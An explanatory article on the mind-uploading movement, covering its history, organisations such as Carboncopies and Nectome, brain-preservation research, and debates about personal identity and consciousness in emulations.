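# Mind uploading and whole brain emulation: the movement, its institutions and its debates

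## What mind uploading is and who has campaigned for it

Mind uploading is the transfer of a person's mind from a brain to a computer or other artificial substrate. Nobody has done it. Since the 1980s, a loose group of roboticists, computer scientists, novelists and campaigners has argued that somebody eventually will. Many of them hope to benefit personally, because a mind that runs as software need not die with its body. They disagree about the method. Some would gradually replace a living brain with computer parts. Others would preserve the brain after death, scan it and run the result. Still others would rebuild the person without using the brain, from a detailed enough record of what they said, wrote and did.

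Most of the technical work is called whole brain emulation (WBE), which means building a computer model that reproduces a brain's internal causal workings at a chosen level of detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it, and probably no more than 5,000 when related work in neuroscience, hardware and software is included. Not all of them want to upload people, since a faithful model of a mouse brain, for example, would be useful for testing drugs.

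### Emulation, simulation and the diary

Arguments about uploading tend to go wrong when people use "simulation" and "emulation" interchangeably, as they often do. Zanichelli and colleagues take their definitions of the two terms from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then both at Oxford. A simulation matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, without necessarily reproducing their internal causes. An emulation matches the outputs by implementing the same internal causal dynamics.

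In their example, someone trains a large language model on everything a person wrote in a diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and may imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up something plausible. A true emulation of the writer's brain would either find the stored trace of that memory or report that there was none. A diary is a small amount of output from a very complicated organ, and a great many different brains could have produced the same pages, so better modelling of the text will not identify the right one.

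Emulations vary in how faithful they are, however, and a poor one might get the childhood memory wrong too. The phrase "a chosen level of detail" also leaves open which level is needed. One modeller might stop at neurons and synapses, while another includes individual molecules. Both could fairly call the result an emulation, but neither could yet show that their level is the one that carries a person's memories and character.

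### Moravec's surgery

The best-known description of uploading comes from *Mind Children*, a 1988 book by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), an article adapted from the book, tells it in the second person, with the reader as the patient.

The patient lies fully conscious in an operating room, next to a powerful computer with no program to run. A robot surgeon opens the skull and places a hand on the surface of the brain. Microscopic instruments on the hand scan the first few millimetres of tissue. Magnetic resonance maps the tissue's chemistry in three dimensions, and arrays of antennas pick up the pulses passing among the neurons. The surgeon uses these measurements to write a program that models the behaviour of that layer, then starts it on the computer. The program receives copies of the real tissue's inputs, and the surgeon adjusts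 it until its signals match the tissue's almost perfectly.

The patient then tests the program with a button. While the patient holds it down, electrodes in the surgeon's hand replace the layer's own signals with the program's output. The patient presses, lets go and presses again, and should notice no difference. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent. The layer still reacts as before, but its output no longer has any effect, so the surgeon cuts it away. The hand sinks a fraction of a millimetre and begins on the next layer. When the skull is empty, the surgeon lifts out the hand, the abandoned body dies, and the program wakes up in a new body of the patient's choosing.

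Moravec expected machines to overtake people, and he told this story because he wanted a process that would give an individual all the machines' advantages without loss of personal identity. He thought transplanting the brain into a robot body would not work, because the brain's fixed intelligence would still hold the person back. The surgery is meant to show that the mind can leave the brain without the person ceasing to exist at any moment. If replacing each thin layer makes no difference, it is hard to say when the patient died. Moravec also thought scanning the whole brain at once would work, and he defended this by arguing that personal identity depends on the pattern and not the flesh. That view has critics, and the surgery is persuasive partly because it seems not to rely on it.

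The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose was not persuaded when he reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books in February 1990. He pointed out that many parts of the cortex do subtle work, and that a patient might well not notice when a small part stopped contributing. As more of the brain was removed, less of the patient would remain to notice anything, so awareness could fade out while the button test kept giving the same reassuring result.

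This seems right about the button. A program that reproduces a layer's signals exactly will also reproduce whatever the patient says next, including "no difference", whether or not the patient's experience has changed. So the test can check function but cannot settle the question about consciousness. Penrose also doubted that a computer could reproduce the function at all, since he holds that conscious thought involves physical processes that cannot be computed. That is a minority position and a much stronger claim than the point about the button.

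The surgery looks better as an account of emulation. Each program only has to match the outputs of its own piece of tissue, so it is a simulation of that piece. But if the pieces are small and the programs are connected as the originals were, together they reproduce the brain's internal causes down to the size of a piece. Moravec's *Dualism Through Reductionism* gives another version, in which the surgeon works on clumps of about 100 neurons. These are smaller than a layer, which makes this version more convincing.

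Moravec also predicted when the hardware would be ready. He estimated that the retina does work equivalent to a billion computer instructions per second, multiplied this by 10,000 for the whole brain, and got 10 trillion. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed in a little over twenty years and personal computers in forty, and both reached it early. But the surgeon also needs a comprehensive understanding of how human neural tissue works, which Moravec mentions only briefly and which no one has yet achieved.

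### Minsky and Merkle

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, argued that this understanding need not be complete. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, Minsky (1994) admitted that replacing a brain would require knowing how each of its trillions of synapses relates to the two cells it bridges, and how it responds to hormones, neurotransmitters and nearby electric fields. But he argued that brains would not work if every detail mattered, and that evolution generally makes a system insensitive to most of what happens inside its smaller parts. A copy should therefore only need to reproduce each part's function well enough to produce its important effects on the other parts.

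That is a good argument that some shortcut exists, but it does not establish which effects are important, and researchers were still debating the list in 2025. Minsky was more casual about construction, suggesting that if suitable machines were invented, a million of them, each assembling a thousand parts per second, could build a brain of a trillion parts in minutes.

Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist at Xerox who had earlier helped to invent public-key cryptography, estimated the cost of imaging a whole human brain in enough detail to trace its wiring. His technical report, *Large Scale Analysis of Neural Structures* (1989), describes a machine that would cut the brain into about 70,000 slices, each a micron thick. A thousand electron microscopes would image the slices over three years at a resolution of a hundredth of a micron, recording roughly 1.3 × 10²¹ points. The microscopes would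 cost half a billion dollars. Computing a map of neurons from the images would have cost $340 billion with the technology of the day, but Merkle assumed that computation would keep getting a hundred times cheaper every decade, which reduced the cost to $34 million after twenty years. He concluded that the project would be feasible with a budget of about $1 billion and the technology available in 10 to 20 years.

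The twenty years ended in 2009 with no such map. Merkle's estimate, by his own account, assumed software that could reconstruct neural tissue fully automatically, which nobody had managed in 1989. The report also deals mainly with structure and discusses the cells' electrical behavior only briefly, on the grounds that a proper discussion would have doubled its length. Still, Merkle made uploading's first technical step look, for the first time, like a large engineering project with a price. His advice to begin with something small, such as a fruit fly, has held up well, since researchers have now mapped the wiring of several adult fly brains but have not mapped any mammal's.

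### Mailing lists and novels

People discussed these ideas in newsletters and by email long before there were institutions devoted to them. *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (Merkle, 1989), published in the newsletter *Foresight Update*, proposed measuring the brain's work in synapse operations per second. In June 1989 Thomas Donaldson asked on a mailing list for cryonics, the freezing of the dead in hope of revival, what an estimate of the brain's computing power was supposed to mean. The moderator of a nanotechnology newsgroup then copied the reply by Merkle (1989) to that group.

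In the 1990s, supporters of uploading met mainly through the Extropian movement. The philosopher Max More and the lawyer Tom Morrow started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988, and an email list followed a few years later. Extropians wanted longer lives, greater intelligence and fewer biological limits, and uploading promised all three. Moravec had written about uploading one patient, but in 1994 *Extropy* published Robin Hanson's essay "If Uploads Come First", in which Hanson considered what would happen to wages and population once people could copy workers. He later expanded this theme in *The Age of Em*.

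SL4, a mailing list that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2001, took its name from his scale of "future shock", which ranked ideas by how strange they were. Uploading was at level three. The list was for level four, which meant superintelligence and the wholesale remaking of minds, so subscribers could treat uploading as familiar even though nobody had demonstrated it in a worm. By then Moravec's operation had become a standard idea known by his name. One web page, *Uploading by the Moravec Procedure*, retells it with a manipulator that branches into billions of nanometre-scale fingers and peels the brain away cell by cell.

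Fiction influenced these ideas, and its writers sometimes examined the problems more carefully than the advocates did. Moravec borrowed one method from Vernor Vinge's *True Names*, in which an old woman going senile keeps writing computer routines to replace the abilities she is losing, and hopes to finish before she dies. Greg Egan's story "Learning to Be Me" (1990) addresses the weak point in the button test. Everyone in it has a small computer in the skull, and a built-in "teacher" corrects the computer whenever its thoughts differ from the brain's. In adulthood, surgeons remove the brain and the computer takes over. The narrator finds that his body no longer obeys him, and realises that he is the computer, that its teacher has failed, and that nobody else can tell.

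In Charles Stross's story "Lobsters" (2001), which became the first chapter of *Accelerando*, the first uploads are spiny lobsters. Researchers have copied them neuron by neuron, and they escape onto the internet and ask a human to help them get away. Any real programme would also start with small animals, so questions about their treatment would arise before the first human upload.

Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who became the field's most persistent organiser, first became interested in the subject as a teenager, when he read Arthur C. Clarke's *The City and the Stars*. People in the novel live for centuries, are stored as patterns in their city's memory banks, and later return in new bodies. Koene got from it the idea that a mind might be information, and therefore something one could work on.

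### Kurzweil's dates

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought uploading to a mass readership and, unlike most advocates, predicted when it would happen. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he expected the necessary computing power, memory and brain scanning to be ready by the early 2030s, with tiny robots in the bloodstream scanning the brain from inside. He allowed some years for refinement and called the end of the 2030s a conservative projection for success. He set the "singularity", his term for a merger of human and machine intelligence that transforms civilisation, at 2045.

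*The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) keeps Kurzweil's forecasts that a machine will match human intelligence in 2029 and that the Singularity will arrive in 2045. It delays uploading by a few years, which is a small change for a technological forecast after two decades. Kurzweil now expects robots to copy a living person's memories and personality in the early 2040s. This still depends on the scanning robots that he predicted in 2005 would arrive in the late 2020s, and they remain hypothetical. His forecasts for AI have fared much better than his forecasts for nanotechnology, and his plan for uploading needs both technologies.

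### Three organisations and three routes

The physicist Suzanne Gildert and Koene founded Carboncopies in May 2010 to pursue "substrate-independent minds", Koene's term for minds whose functions can run on more than one kind of hardware. On its early website, the Carboncopies Foundation stressed that it did not advocate any particular method. It planned to assess the relevant sciences realistically, keep a roadmap and support the various fields. In practice it has settled on whole brain emulation.

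The Carboncopies Foundation has not produced an emulation, but its work, mostly discussion, has been fairly useful. It counts more than 25 workshops, 10 publications and 150 volunteers. In February 2025 it released a workshop on its Brain Emulation Challenge, which concerns how to turn brain data into working models and how to check the results against a known answer. In 2026 it was running a weekly journal club on how brains store memories and offering to vet start-ups and research claims for investors and journalists. To its credit, when posts about an "uploaded" fruit fly went viral, the foundation replied that no fly had been uploaded and called for agreed criteria of success.

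Dmitry Itskov, a Russian media entrepreneur, started the 2045 Initiative in 2011 with a four-stage plan. Avatar A, due by 2020, would be a humanlike robot that a person controlled through a brain–computer interface. Avatar B, due by 2025, would keep a human brain alive inside an artificial body. Avatar C would move the personality into an artificial brain by 2035, and Avatar D would give it a body of light, like a hologram, by 2045. Itskov promoted the plan at two Global Future 2045 congresses, in Moscow in 2012 and in New York in 2013, where the speakers included Koene and Martine Rothblatt.

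Two of the four deadlines have now passed. Avatar A has a partial counterpart in the brain implants that let some paralysed people move robotic arms, though that research began well before Itskov and owes little to him. Avatar B has no counterpart. The closest is the human head transplant, which MIT Technology Review discussed in an October feature, *Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind* (2026). The surgeon Sergio Canavero pointed the magazine to an experiment on three pigs, which stood and walked unsteadily after his team cut their spinal cords and treated them with a surgical sealant. The spinal rehabilitation specialist Grégoire Courtine responded that no existing technology could make a head transplant work. Itskov's version would have been even harder, because an artificial body would also have had to keep the brain alive. The congresses gave scattered researchers a platform and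 a good deal of press coverage, but the engineering plan has failed at its second step.

Rothblatt, who founded the biotechnology company United Therapeutics, chose an approach that doesn't use the brain itself. Terasem, the movement she created with her wife Bina, invites people to build "mindfiles", which are collections of their writings, pictures, recordings and answers to questions. Future software would turn a mindfile into a "mindclone", a conscious digital version of the person. Moravec had imagined a similar idea, a computer worn like eyeglasses that watches its owner for decades, learns to anticipate every response and takes over the owner's life at death. Terasem's showpiece is BINA48, a talking robotic head and shoulders that Hanson Robotics modelled on Bina Rothblatt and that draws on long interviews with her.

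This is the only one of the three routes with a product the public can already use, though in a limited form. MIT Technology Review describes the goal of mindclones as "conscious software avatars" and their present status as "available in unconscious formats". Digital Trends' *Do you want to live forever?* calls the mindfile the most achievable option in the short term, but says it would not necessarily continue anyone's consciousness.

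The diary example applies almost exactly to a mindfile, which is a very large diary, and a language model trained on one is a simulation. Adding video, voice and decades of messages narrows the range of people who could have produced the record, so the imitation should improve, but it does not add what the person never expressed. The quantity of data is not the obstacle. Minsky cited experiments by Thomas Landauer in which people retained no more than about two bits per second, which over a hundred years makes some three billion bits, less than a compact disc holds. A few hours of home video contain more bits than that, but they record different information from what the person retained.

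Rothblatt argues in *Virtually Human* (2014) that the objection demands the wrong kind of copy. In her view, a mind need not reproduce the anatomy of a brain, just as aeroplanes fly without reproducing the anatomy of birds. She holds that a person's identity consists of characteristic mannerisms, attitudes, beliefs, feelings, values and recollections, and that a good mindfile could capture enough of these. A copy with gaps in its memory could still be the same person, she argues, since people forget most of what happens to them and remain themselves.

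The point about forgetting is partly right. Losing a childhood memory does not turn anyone into somebody else, and a developer could train a mindclone to say it doesn't know when the file has no answer, which would deal with the invented memory. But a person who has forgotten an afternoon in 1974 was still shaped by it, and by thousands of others that were never written down. The mindclone has only whatever traces of their influence are in the record. The comparison with flight also depends on the point in dispute. Everyone agrees on what counts as flying, and anyone can see whether an aeroplane does it, but nobody can tell by looking at a mindclone that talks exactly like Bina Rothblatt whether she is there.

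## Preserving brains for later uploading, and whether the person would survive

Nobody can yet scan a human brain in enough detail to upload it. For *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) asked neuroscientists when the first human brain emulation would exist, and the median answer was around 2125. Most people alive today will be dead by then, and a brain begins to deteriorate within minutes of the heart stopping. Anyone who hopes to be uploaded probably needs a way to keep their brain's structure intact for a century or more.

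### Cryonics

Cryonicists have tried to preserve brains with cold since the 1960s. In the modern procedure, a team waits for a declaration of death, then cools the body, washes out the blood and pumps in antifreeze compounds called cryoprotectants. At a high enough concentration, these vitrify the tissue, making it set like glass instead of freezing. The body, or sometimes only the head, then goes into liquid nitrogen at −196°C. Max Harms (2026) reports in *Nectome: All That I Know* that the two largest providers, Alcor in Arizona and the Cryonics Institute in Michigan, have each preserved about 250 people in roughly 50 years. Nobody has ever revived a complex organism preserved this way, as Aurelia Song, a critic of conventional cryonics, stresses in Asterisk's *Brain Freeze*.

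Cryonics and the uploading movement have many of the same people. Max More, who co-founded *Extropy*, ran Alcor for most of the 2010s, and Ralph Merkle has served on its board. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, include staff or members of Alcor, the Carboncopies Foundation and two organisations discussed below, the Brain Preservation Foundation and Nectome. ("Biostasis" covers preservation by cold, by chemicals or by both.)

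Many cryonicists, however, hope to get their own bodies back, repaired by very small machines, and regard an upload as a copy of somebody who has died. McKenzie and colleagues asked 22 practitioners how likely it was that three methods would ever be technically able to revive anyone preserved by 2025. The average estimates were 62% for whole brain emulation, 53% for rebuilding the body molecule by molecule, and 23% for more conventional repair of cells. Sixteen of the 22 at least leaned towards calling emulation a genuine revival, and five leaned the other way. The dispute matters in practice because the method that best preserves a brain's wiring also makes biological revival much harder.

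### Delay, ice and shrinkage

The worst damage in cryonics usually happens before cooling begins. When circulation stops, the cells lining the brain's capillaries swell and clots form, so many vessels stay blocked even after a pump restarts the flow. Cryoprotectant cannot reach the tissue beyond the blockages, so that tissue later freezes. The remedy is to start quickly, but according to the manual *Human Cryopreservation Procedures* (de Wolf and Platt, 2019), treatment near the facility is possible in only a minority of cases. Harms assigns a 90% probability that most clients wait more than a day between legal death and cryopreservation.

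Ice crystals push cells apart and tear the connections between them. Vitrification avoids this, but it needs a very concentrated cryoprotectant solution, which dries out the brain. Water leaves through the blood–brain barrier, the tight lining of the brain's vessels, much faster than cryoprotectant can enter, so the brain can lose half its weight or more. *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*, by German and colleagues, reports that gradual loading reduced mouse brains to about 45% of their normal mass. Alternating strong and weak solutions could keep the mass normal, but the brains then swelled when the cryoprotectant was washed out.

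Cryonicists treat a shrunken brain as a sign that the perfusion went well. But the tissue is so squashed together that a microscopist cannot trace a nerve fibre through it, or tell whether the wiring is intact but compressed, or broken.

Greg Fahy and colleagues at the company 21st Century Medicine tried to find out by reversing the shrinkage, and reported their results in a January 2026 preprint. Andrew McKenzie's *Honey, I shrunk the brain* (2026) gives a careful account of them. The team perfused rabbit brains with a standard vitrification solution, diluted it to various strengths and then fixed the tissue. At a concentration of 5 molar the tissue was still badly shrunken. At 3 molar the neurons looked much more normal and synapses were visible, though McKenzie could not always tell whether he was looking at one fibre or two. At 1 molar some neurons had burst. Fahy's team says that adding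 other dissolved substances prevents the bursting even when all the cryoprotectant is removed, but has not yet published those data.

The same preprint includes one human brain, from a 73-year-old cancer patient whose brain had been short of oxygen for two days before death and then went three hours without perfusion. Partial rehydration returned the cells to roughly their usual shapes, so the shrinkage is at least partly reversible. But the team examined the rehydrated samples only with a light microscope, which cannot show whether the connections between neurons can be traced. Nobody has yet shown that a vitrified brain keeps its connectome.

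Cryonicists reply that a brain that is unreadable today may be readable later. McKenzie argues that tracing fibres under a microscope can show that preservation worked but not that it failed, because each cell may contain a distinctive mix of molecules that would let future software match up broken pieces. This is a fair point about the test, but it is less helpful to someone choosing a provider because it doesn't indicate how much damage is too much.

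### Fixing the brain first

Aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation combines the chemical fixation used in neuroscience with the cold storage used in cryonics. Aldehydes, the family of chemicals that includes formaldehyde, fix a brain almost instantly, but neuroscientists had no way to keep a fixed brain for a century. Cryonicists could keep brains indefinitely but damaged them in the process of storing them. Song, who had studied computer science at MIT, joined 21st Century Medicine to work with Fahy on combining the two methods.

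*Aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation* (2015) describes a procedure that begins by flushing out the blood and pumping in glutaraldehyde, which links neighbouring proteins together and holds the cells' structure in place. A detergent then loosens the blood–brain barrier. This step was the hardest to get right, since long perfusion alone did not prevent dehydration. Ethylene glycol, an antifreeze, is then added in slowly rising concentrations over several hours, up to 65%, before the brain is vitrified at −135°C. The paper reports crisp synapses and easily traceable fibres in both rabbit and pig brains after rewarming.

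Fixation kills every cell it reaches, and no current technology can undo the chemical links it forms. Reviving the body would require machines that could rebuild tissue molecule by molecule. This damage matters much less for uploading, because the scan only has to read the tissue's structure.

### The Brain Preservation Prize

The neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth co-founded the Brain Preservation Foundation in 2010, largely because he did not believe the cryonics companies. He later described its prize as a challenge to them to "put up or shut up". An anonymous donor, since identified as Saar Wilf, provided $100,000. To win, a team had to preserve an entire mammal brain so that an examiner could trace its synapses back to the neurons they came from, and make a solid case that the brain would last at least 100 years. A smaller award, which Gizmodo put at $26,735, was offered for an animal such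 as a rabbit.

The judging was unusually strict. According to Nectome's *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation*, which Song wrote, Hayworth watched her preserve, vitrify and rewarm a rabbit and a pig over three days, and kept the samples sealed with tamper-proof stickers when he was not watching them. He cut and imaged them himself at his own laboratory, at resolutions of 8 and 16 nanometres; a synapse is typically about 100 nanometres wide. The foundation's sampling plan included both regions that looked suspicious to the naked eye and others chosen arbitrarily or at random. Hayworth and the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung then traced neurons through the three-dimensional images. They awarded the small prize in 2016 and the large one in 2018, and the foundation published its evaluation images of the pig brain for others to check.

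Song had volunteered at the foundation before she entered, so the contest was not fully independent, though the public images make up for much of that. The limits of the test itself matter more. Nobody can image a whole pig brain at this resolution, so Song's statement that the method keeps "every synapse intact" is an inference from small samples. The animals were healthy and under anaesthesia when the surgery began, and the pumps took over directly from the heart. Nobody tried to read a memory from either brain. McKenzie and colleagues noted that, as of 2025, no method had preserved a whole human brain to this standard.

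### Nectome

Song and a fellow MIT graduate, Michael McCanna, founded Nectome around 2016 to offer the procedure to people. In March 2018 MIT Technology Review reported the plan, which Song described as "100 percent fatal". The company intended to connect terminally ill clients to the pumps while they were alive and under anaesthesia, and the procedure would have killed them. Twenty-five people had paid refundable deposits of $10,000 to join a waiting list. Within weeks the MIT Media Lab ended a subcontract under which one of its neuroscientists had worked with Nectome on a federal grant. The lab said that neuroscientists could not yet tell whether any method preserved all the kinds of molecule involved in memory and the mind.

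Harms thinks the press was unfair because the clients would have been dying anyway. He is right about the clients, but the lab's scientific objection did not depend on whether they were dying.

The law was a bigger obstacle than the publicity. American doctors may not start the procedure on a living patient, so Song had to make it work after death. She first hoped for a two-hour window, which would have let Nectome work with ordinary hospices. But her best human result came from a 46-year-old man with motor neurone disease who had chosen an assisted death and donated his body. She began perfusing it 90 minutes after he died. Parts of the brain received no fluid, and Hayworth judged that even the better parts were not traceable. In another case, which did not involve Nectome, pathologists fixed a brain about 20 hours after an assisted suicide. They could still see synapses, but *Organ donation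 and brain preservation after assisted dying* reports extensive holes in the tissue.

Nectome's answer was to plan the death and operate very quickly. In *Ultrastructural preservation of a whole large mammal brain*, a March 2026 preprint, Song and colleagues adapted the method to pigs whose hearts had already stopped, and examined the brains with light microscopy and three-dimensional electron microscopy. They describe the preserved brains as traceable, and report that washing out the blood must start within about 14 minutes of cardiac arrest.

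That limit comes from three pigs, with one success at 13.8 minutes and failures at 18.3 and 22.8 minutes, according to *How Long Is the Brain Perfusable After Global Ischemia?* (Kalfus, Ward and colleagues, 2026). The company's own limit of 12 minutes comes from earlier experiments on rats and leaves a small margin. Kalfus and colleagues, two of whom work at Nectome, also reviewed 60 studies in several species. They found that perfusion gets worse with time, but found no consistent moment at which it fails. Twelve minutes is a sensible rule, but results from three pigs cannot show that it is safe for an elderly person with diseased arteries.

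Good flow does not guarantee good preservation, either. In *Perfusion quality does not necessarily predict ultrastructural preservation after hyperosmotic brain perfusion* (2026), Slaughter, Garrood and colleagues tested a fixative containing dehydrating agents on three human brains and one dog's. The perfusion looked adequate or better on scans and to the naked eye, but electron microscopy showed shrunken fibres and distorted membranes. They did not use Nectome's solution, but the result suggests that a client's family should want to see electron micrographs.

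Nectome has arranged one outside test of the newer method. Andrew Critch, a co-founder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, watched Song preserve a rat after a five-minute delay. Song stored half of the brain at −32°C and the other half overnight in an oven at 60°C, to imitate a longer period at room temperature. Critch chose slices at random, took them to a microscopy laboratory in Berkeley and consulted neuroscientists, then concluded that both halves were traceable. He recommended a $550,000 investment, which the company received. The only evidence for very long-term storage is a calculation in the pig preprint. According to Future Timeline's *Brain cryopreservation takes a notable step forward* (2026), the preprint projects that key molecules would degrade by as little as 0.1% over about 6,000 years at about −35°C.

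Nectome opened advance sales in March 2026 with *Less Dead*, a launch announcement by Song. Clients must be terminally ill, travel to Oregon and use medical aid in dying, in which a doctor prescribes lethal drugs that patients take themselves. The company is neutral about revival and asks clients whether they would accept destructive uploading. Harms, who wants Nectome to succeed and bought two preservations, says the standard price is $250,000, with early offers from $20,000.

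He also identifies what may be the biggest technical gap. Nectome's pigs were young and healthy, and did not die from swallowing drugs. A patient in Oregon may take an hour or several hours to die, and the brain could run short of oxygen during that time. Harms thinks it 75% likely that Nectome will lose significant parts of many early clients while it learns. Nectome had not yet carried out the procedure on any client when he visited in late March. In May, Hoodline's *Portland brain freezing startup plots leap from pig to people* (2026) reported that the company planned, within months, to invite terminally ill volunteers to donate their bodies for research.

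### Whether structure stores memory

All of this assumes that an inactive brain still contains its owner's memories. There is good evidence that memories do not need continuous electrical activity. Surgeons sometimes cool patients and stop their circulation for about half an hour, and the brain falls electrically silent during that time. *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* notes that these patients routinely recover. But their recovery shows only that a living brain can restart itself, not that a scanner could find everything the brain uses to do so.

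Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 neuroscientists in 2024, of whom 33 specialized in the physical traces of memory and 279 had presented work at a computational neuroscience conference. About 70% agreed that long-term memory consists mainly of lasting changes in which neurons connect and how strongly, rather than in finer molecular detail. Yet only 46% agreed that one could in principle read a specific memory from a static snapshot of a whole brain, even one that included its molecules, while 32% disagreed.

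The survey then asked respondents to imagine a brain that somebody had preserved perfectly with the aldehyde method.

| Question | Median probability |
|---|---|
| Could it retain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories? | 41% |
| Could it support an emulation with the original's memories, using recordings only from other members of the species? | 40% |
| Could it do so with recordings from the same individual's living brain cells? | 62% |

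The answers behind the first median were split, with one group near 10% and another near 75%. The first two medians are also oddly close, since creating an emulation that remembers everything should require far more information than decoding a single memory. Many respondents may have been expressing a general attitude towards the idea. The third figure is bad news for anyone preserved today, because nobody has made such recordings of their brain.

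Response rates were low, at 12% for the specialists and 7% for the others, and two of the three authors work for organisations involved in brain preservation. The survey is still much better evidence than the confidence of people selling the service. The specialists were somewhat more doubtful, giving a median of 30% on the first question against 50% for the others, though the difference was not statistically significant.

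Practitioners are less optimistic than one might expect of people who have mostly chosen to work in the field. In the forecasts by McKenzie and colleagues, 81% accepted the connection-based account of memory, and the same share would accept traceable wiring as strong evidence that a person's memories had survived. But on average they gave a 38% chance that present methods would lose the person even under ideal conditions. They gave similar odds of dying too far from a provider (36%), of a badly performed procedure (35%) and of the storage organisation failing (33%). These risks overlap, so multiplying them would not give an overall chance of success.

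### One scan, two copies

Suppose a laboratory scans the preserved brain of a woman named Ada and makes a perfect emulation of it. The laboratory runs one copy in Oslo and another in Lima. Both remember Ada's childhood, and both say they are Ada.

According to the pattern view, which Moravec defended, a person survives wherever the right mental pattern continues. Both copies have Ada's pattern, so both should be Ada. But if both are Ada, then the Oslo copy is the Lima copy, which is false because they are in different cities and will soon have different memories, and one could be deleted while the other carried on. The philosopher Bernard Williams made this objection in 1956, using two men who both seem to remember the life of Guy Fawkes.

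One could amend the pattern view so that Ada survives only if there is a single copy. Then whether she wakes up in Oslo would depend on whether a technician in Lima presses a button, even though the button does nothing to the computer in Oslo. David Lewis proposed in 1976 that in such cases there were two people all along, who shared everything until the split. This avoids a logical contradiction, but it implies that the bride at Ada's wedding was two people. Among advocates of uploading, Michael Cerullo holds that a person can branch, and some who share that view think deleting any branch would kill someone. Hayworth puts more weight on memories, so he might allow a deletion if the memories continued elsewhere.

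In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit concluded that the puzzle matters less than it seems to. He argued that what matters for Ada is whether somebody in the future will be connected to her by memory, intention and character. In his view, if one copy would give her that connection, making a second would not take it away, so she would lose nothing important even if she were identical to neither.

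This is the best answer available to an uploader, though it is hard to accept. If a harmless scan had left Ada alive but with only a week to live, the copies in Oslo and Lima might not comfort her much, but Parfit thought she should regard them as about as good as ordinary survival. Philosophers remain divided. In a poll cited by McKenzie and colleagues, 40% said a teletransporter, which destroys a body and builds a replica elsewhere, would kill the traveller, and 35% said the traveller would survive.

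David Chalmers described a different route in "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" (2010), a slower version of Moravec's surgery in which an equivalent circuit replaces 1% of a working brain each month for 100 months. If no single replacement ends the person's life, the person at the end is the same one who began. A critic can answer that small losses add up, just as a man can go bald one hair at a time. Chalmers left open the general question of survival but said he would be happy to upload gradually.

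This method wouldn't work with a preserved brain, because the brain has no activity for the circuits to take over and the person has already died. Ada's case for survival has to rest on the pattern view or on Parfit's argument.

### Whether the copies would be conscious

Neither helps Ada much if the copies have no experiences. John Searle gave a famous reason for thinking they would not in "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980). He imagined a man who speaks no Chinese operating a vast system of water pipes, with a valve for every synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. The system gives the right answers, but Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. A computer model of a storm doesn't make anyone wet, and Searle concluded that copying the formal pattern of a brain's activity likewise leaves out whatever biological power produces a mind.

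Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by the role it plays, including what causes it and what it causes. They reply that the man is only one part of the system, and that nobody expects a single neuron to understand Chinese either. Unlike a simulated storm, a simulated calculation is a real one. If thinking is more like arithmetic than like rain, a good enough emulation really thinks. Searle's example illustrates the possibility that it doesn't, but does not prove it.

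The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory gives a more specific objection. It identifies consciousness with Φ (phi), the degree to which a physical system's parts constrain one another as a whole. The theory applies this measure to the hardware and ignores the program. A conventional computer has a low Φ whatever it is running, so a perfect emulation on one would behave like Ada but feel almost nothing. Hardware wired like a brain might be conscious, and some practitioners think an emulation would need brain-like chips.

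The best functionalist reply is another argument by Chalmers, from 1995, in which he imagined swapping neurons one at a time for chips that do exactly the same job. If consciousness vanished along the way, it would either go out suddenly with one neuron or fade, as Penrose had suggested, while the person, thinking normally and paying attention, went on sincerely reporting bright colours. Chalmers found both outcomes very implausible and concluded that the experience would stay. Integrated information theorists accept the outcome he rejects and think the reports would be wrong. His argument makes functionalism more attractive, but it depends on trusting people's reports about their own experience in the situation where the theories disagree.

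## Scanning a brain and running it on a computer

Even if a preserved brain contains its owner's memories, someone still has to extract them. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) divides the work into three stages. The first is to scan the brain. The second is to interpret the scan by turning the images into a database of neurons, synapses and their properties. The third is to simulate the brain by running the database on a computer, with some kind of body and surroundings attached. This roadmap came out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford whose participants included Merkle, Hanson, Koene and Hayworth.

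### The 2008 roadmap

The plan assumes what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that an emulation can ignore everything in the brain below some level of detail. A physicist can model a laser accurately without following each atom in it, because the small-scale details average out. Nobody can do this with turbulent water, where small eddies change large ones. If brains are like turbulent water in this respect, emulation may be impossible.

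The roadmap lists eleven possible levels, from broad functional modules down to quantum interactions between molecules. In an informal poll, most workshop participants thought that emulation would need something between levels 4 and 6. For a human brain, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated these requirements:

| Level | What the model includes | Operations per second | Memory (terabytes) | Earliest year a $1 million computer is fast enough |
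|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Neurons that fire, and synapses that change | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 | 2019–2042 |
| 5 | Also ion channels, currents and voltages within each cell | 10²² | 10,000 | 2033–2068 |
| 6 | Also concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10²⁵ | 1,000,000 | 2044–2087 |

The earlier years are based on the past rate of improvement in supercomputers, and the later years on the slower rate for ordinary computers. A $1 billion project would reach the same point 11 to 19 years sooner. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if level 5 is enough.

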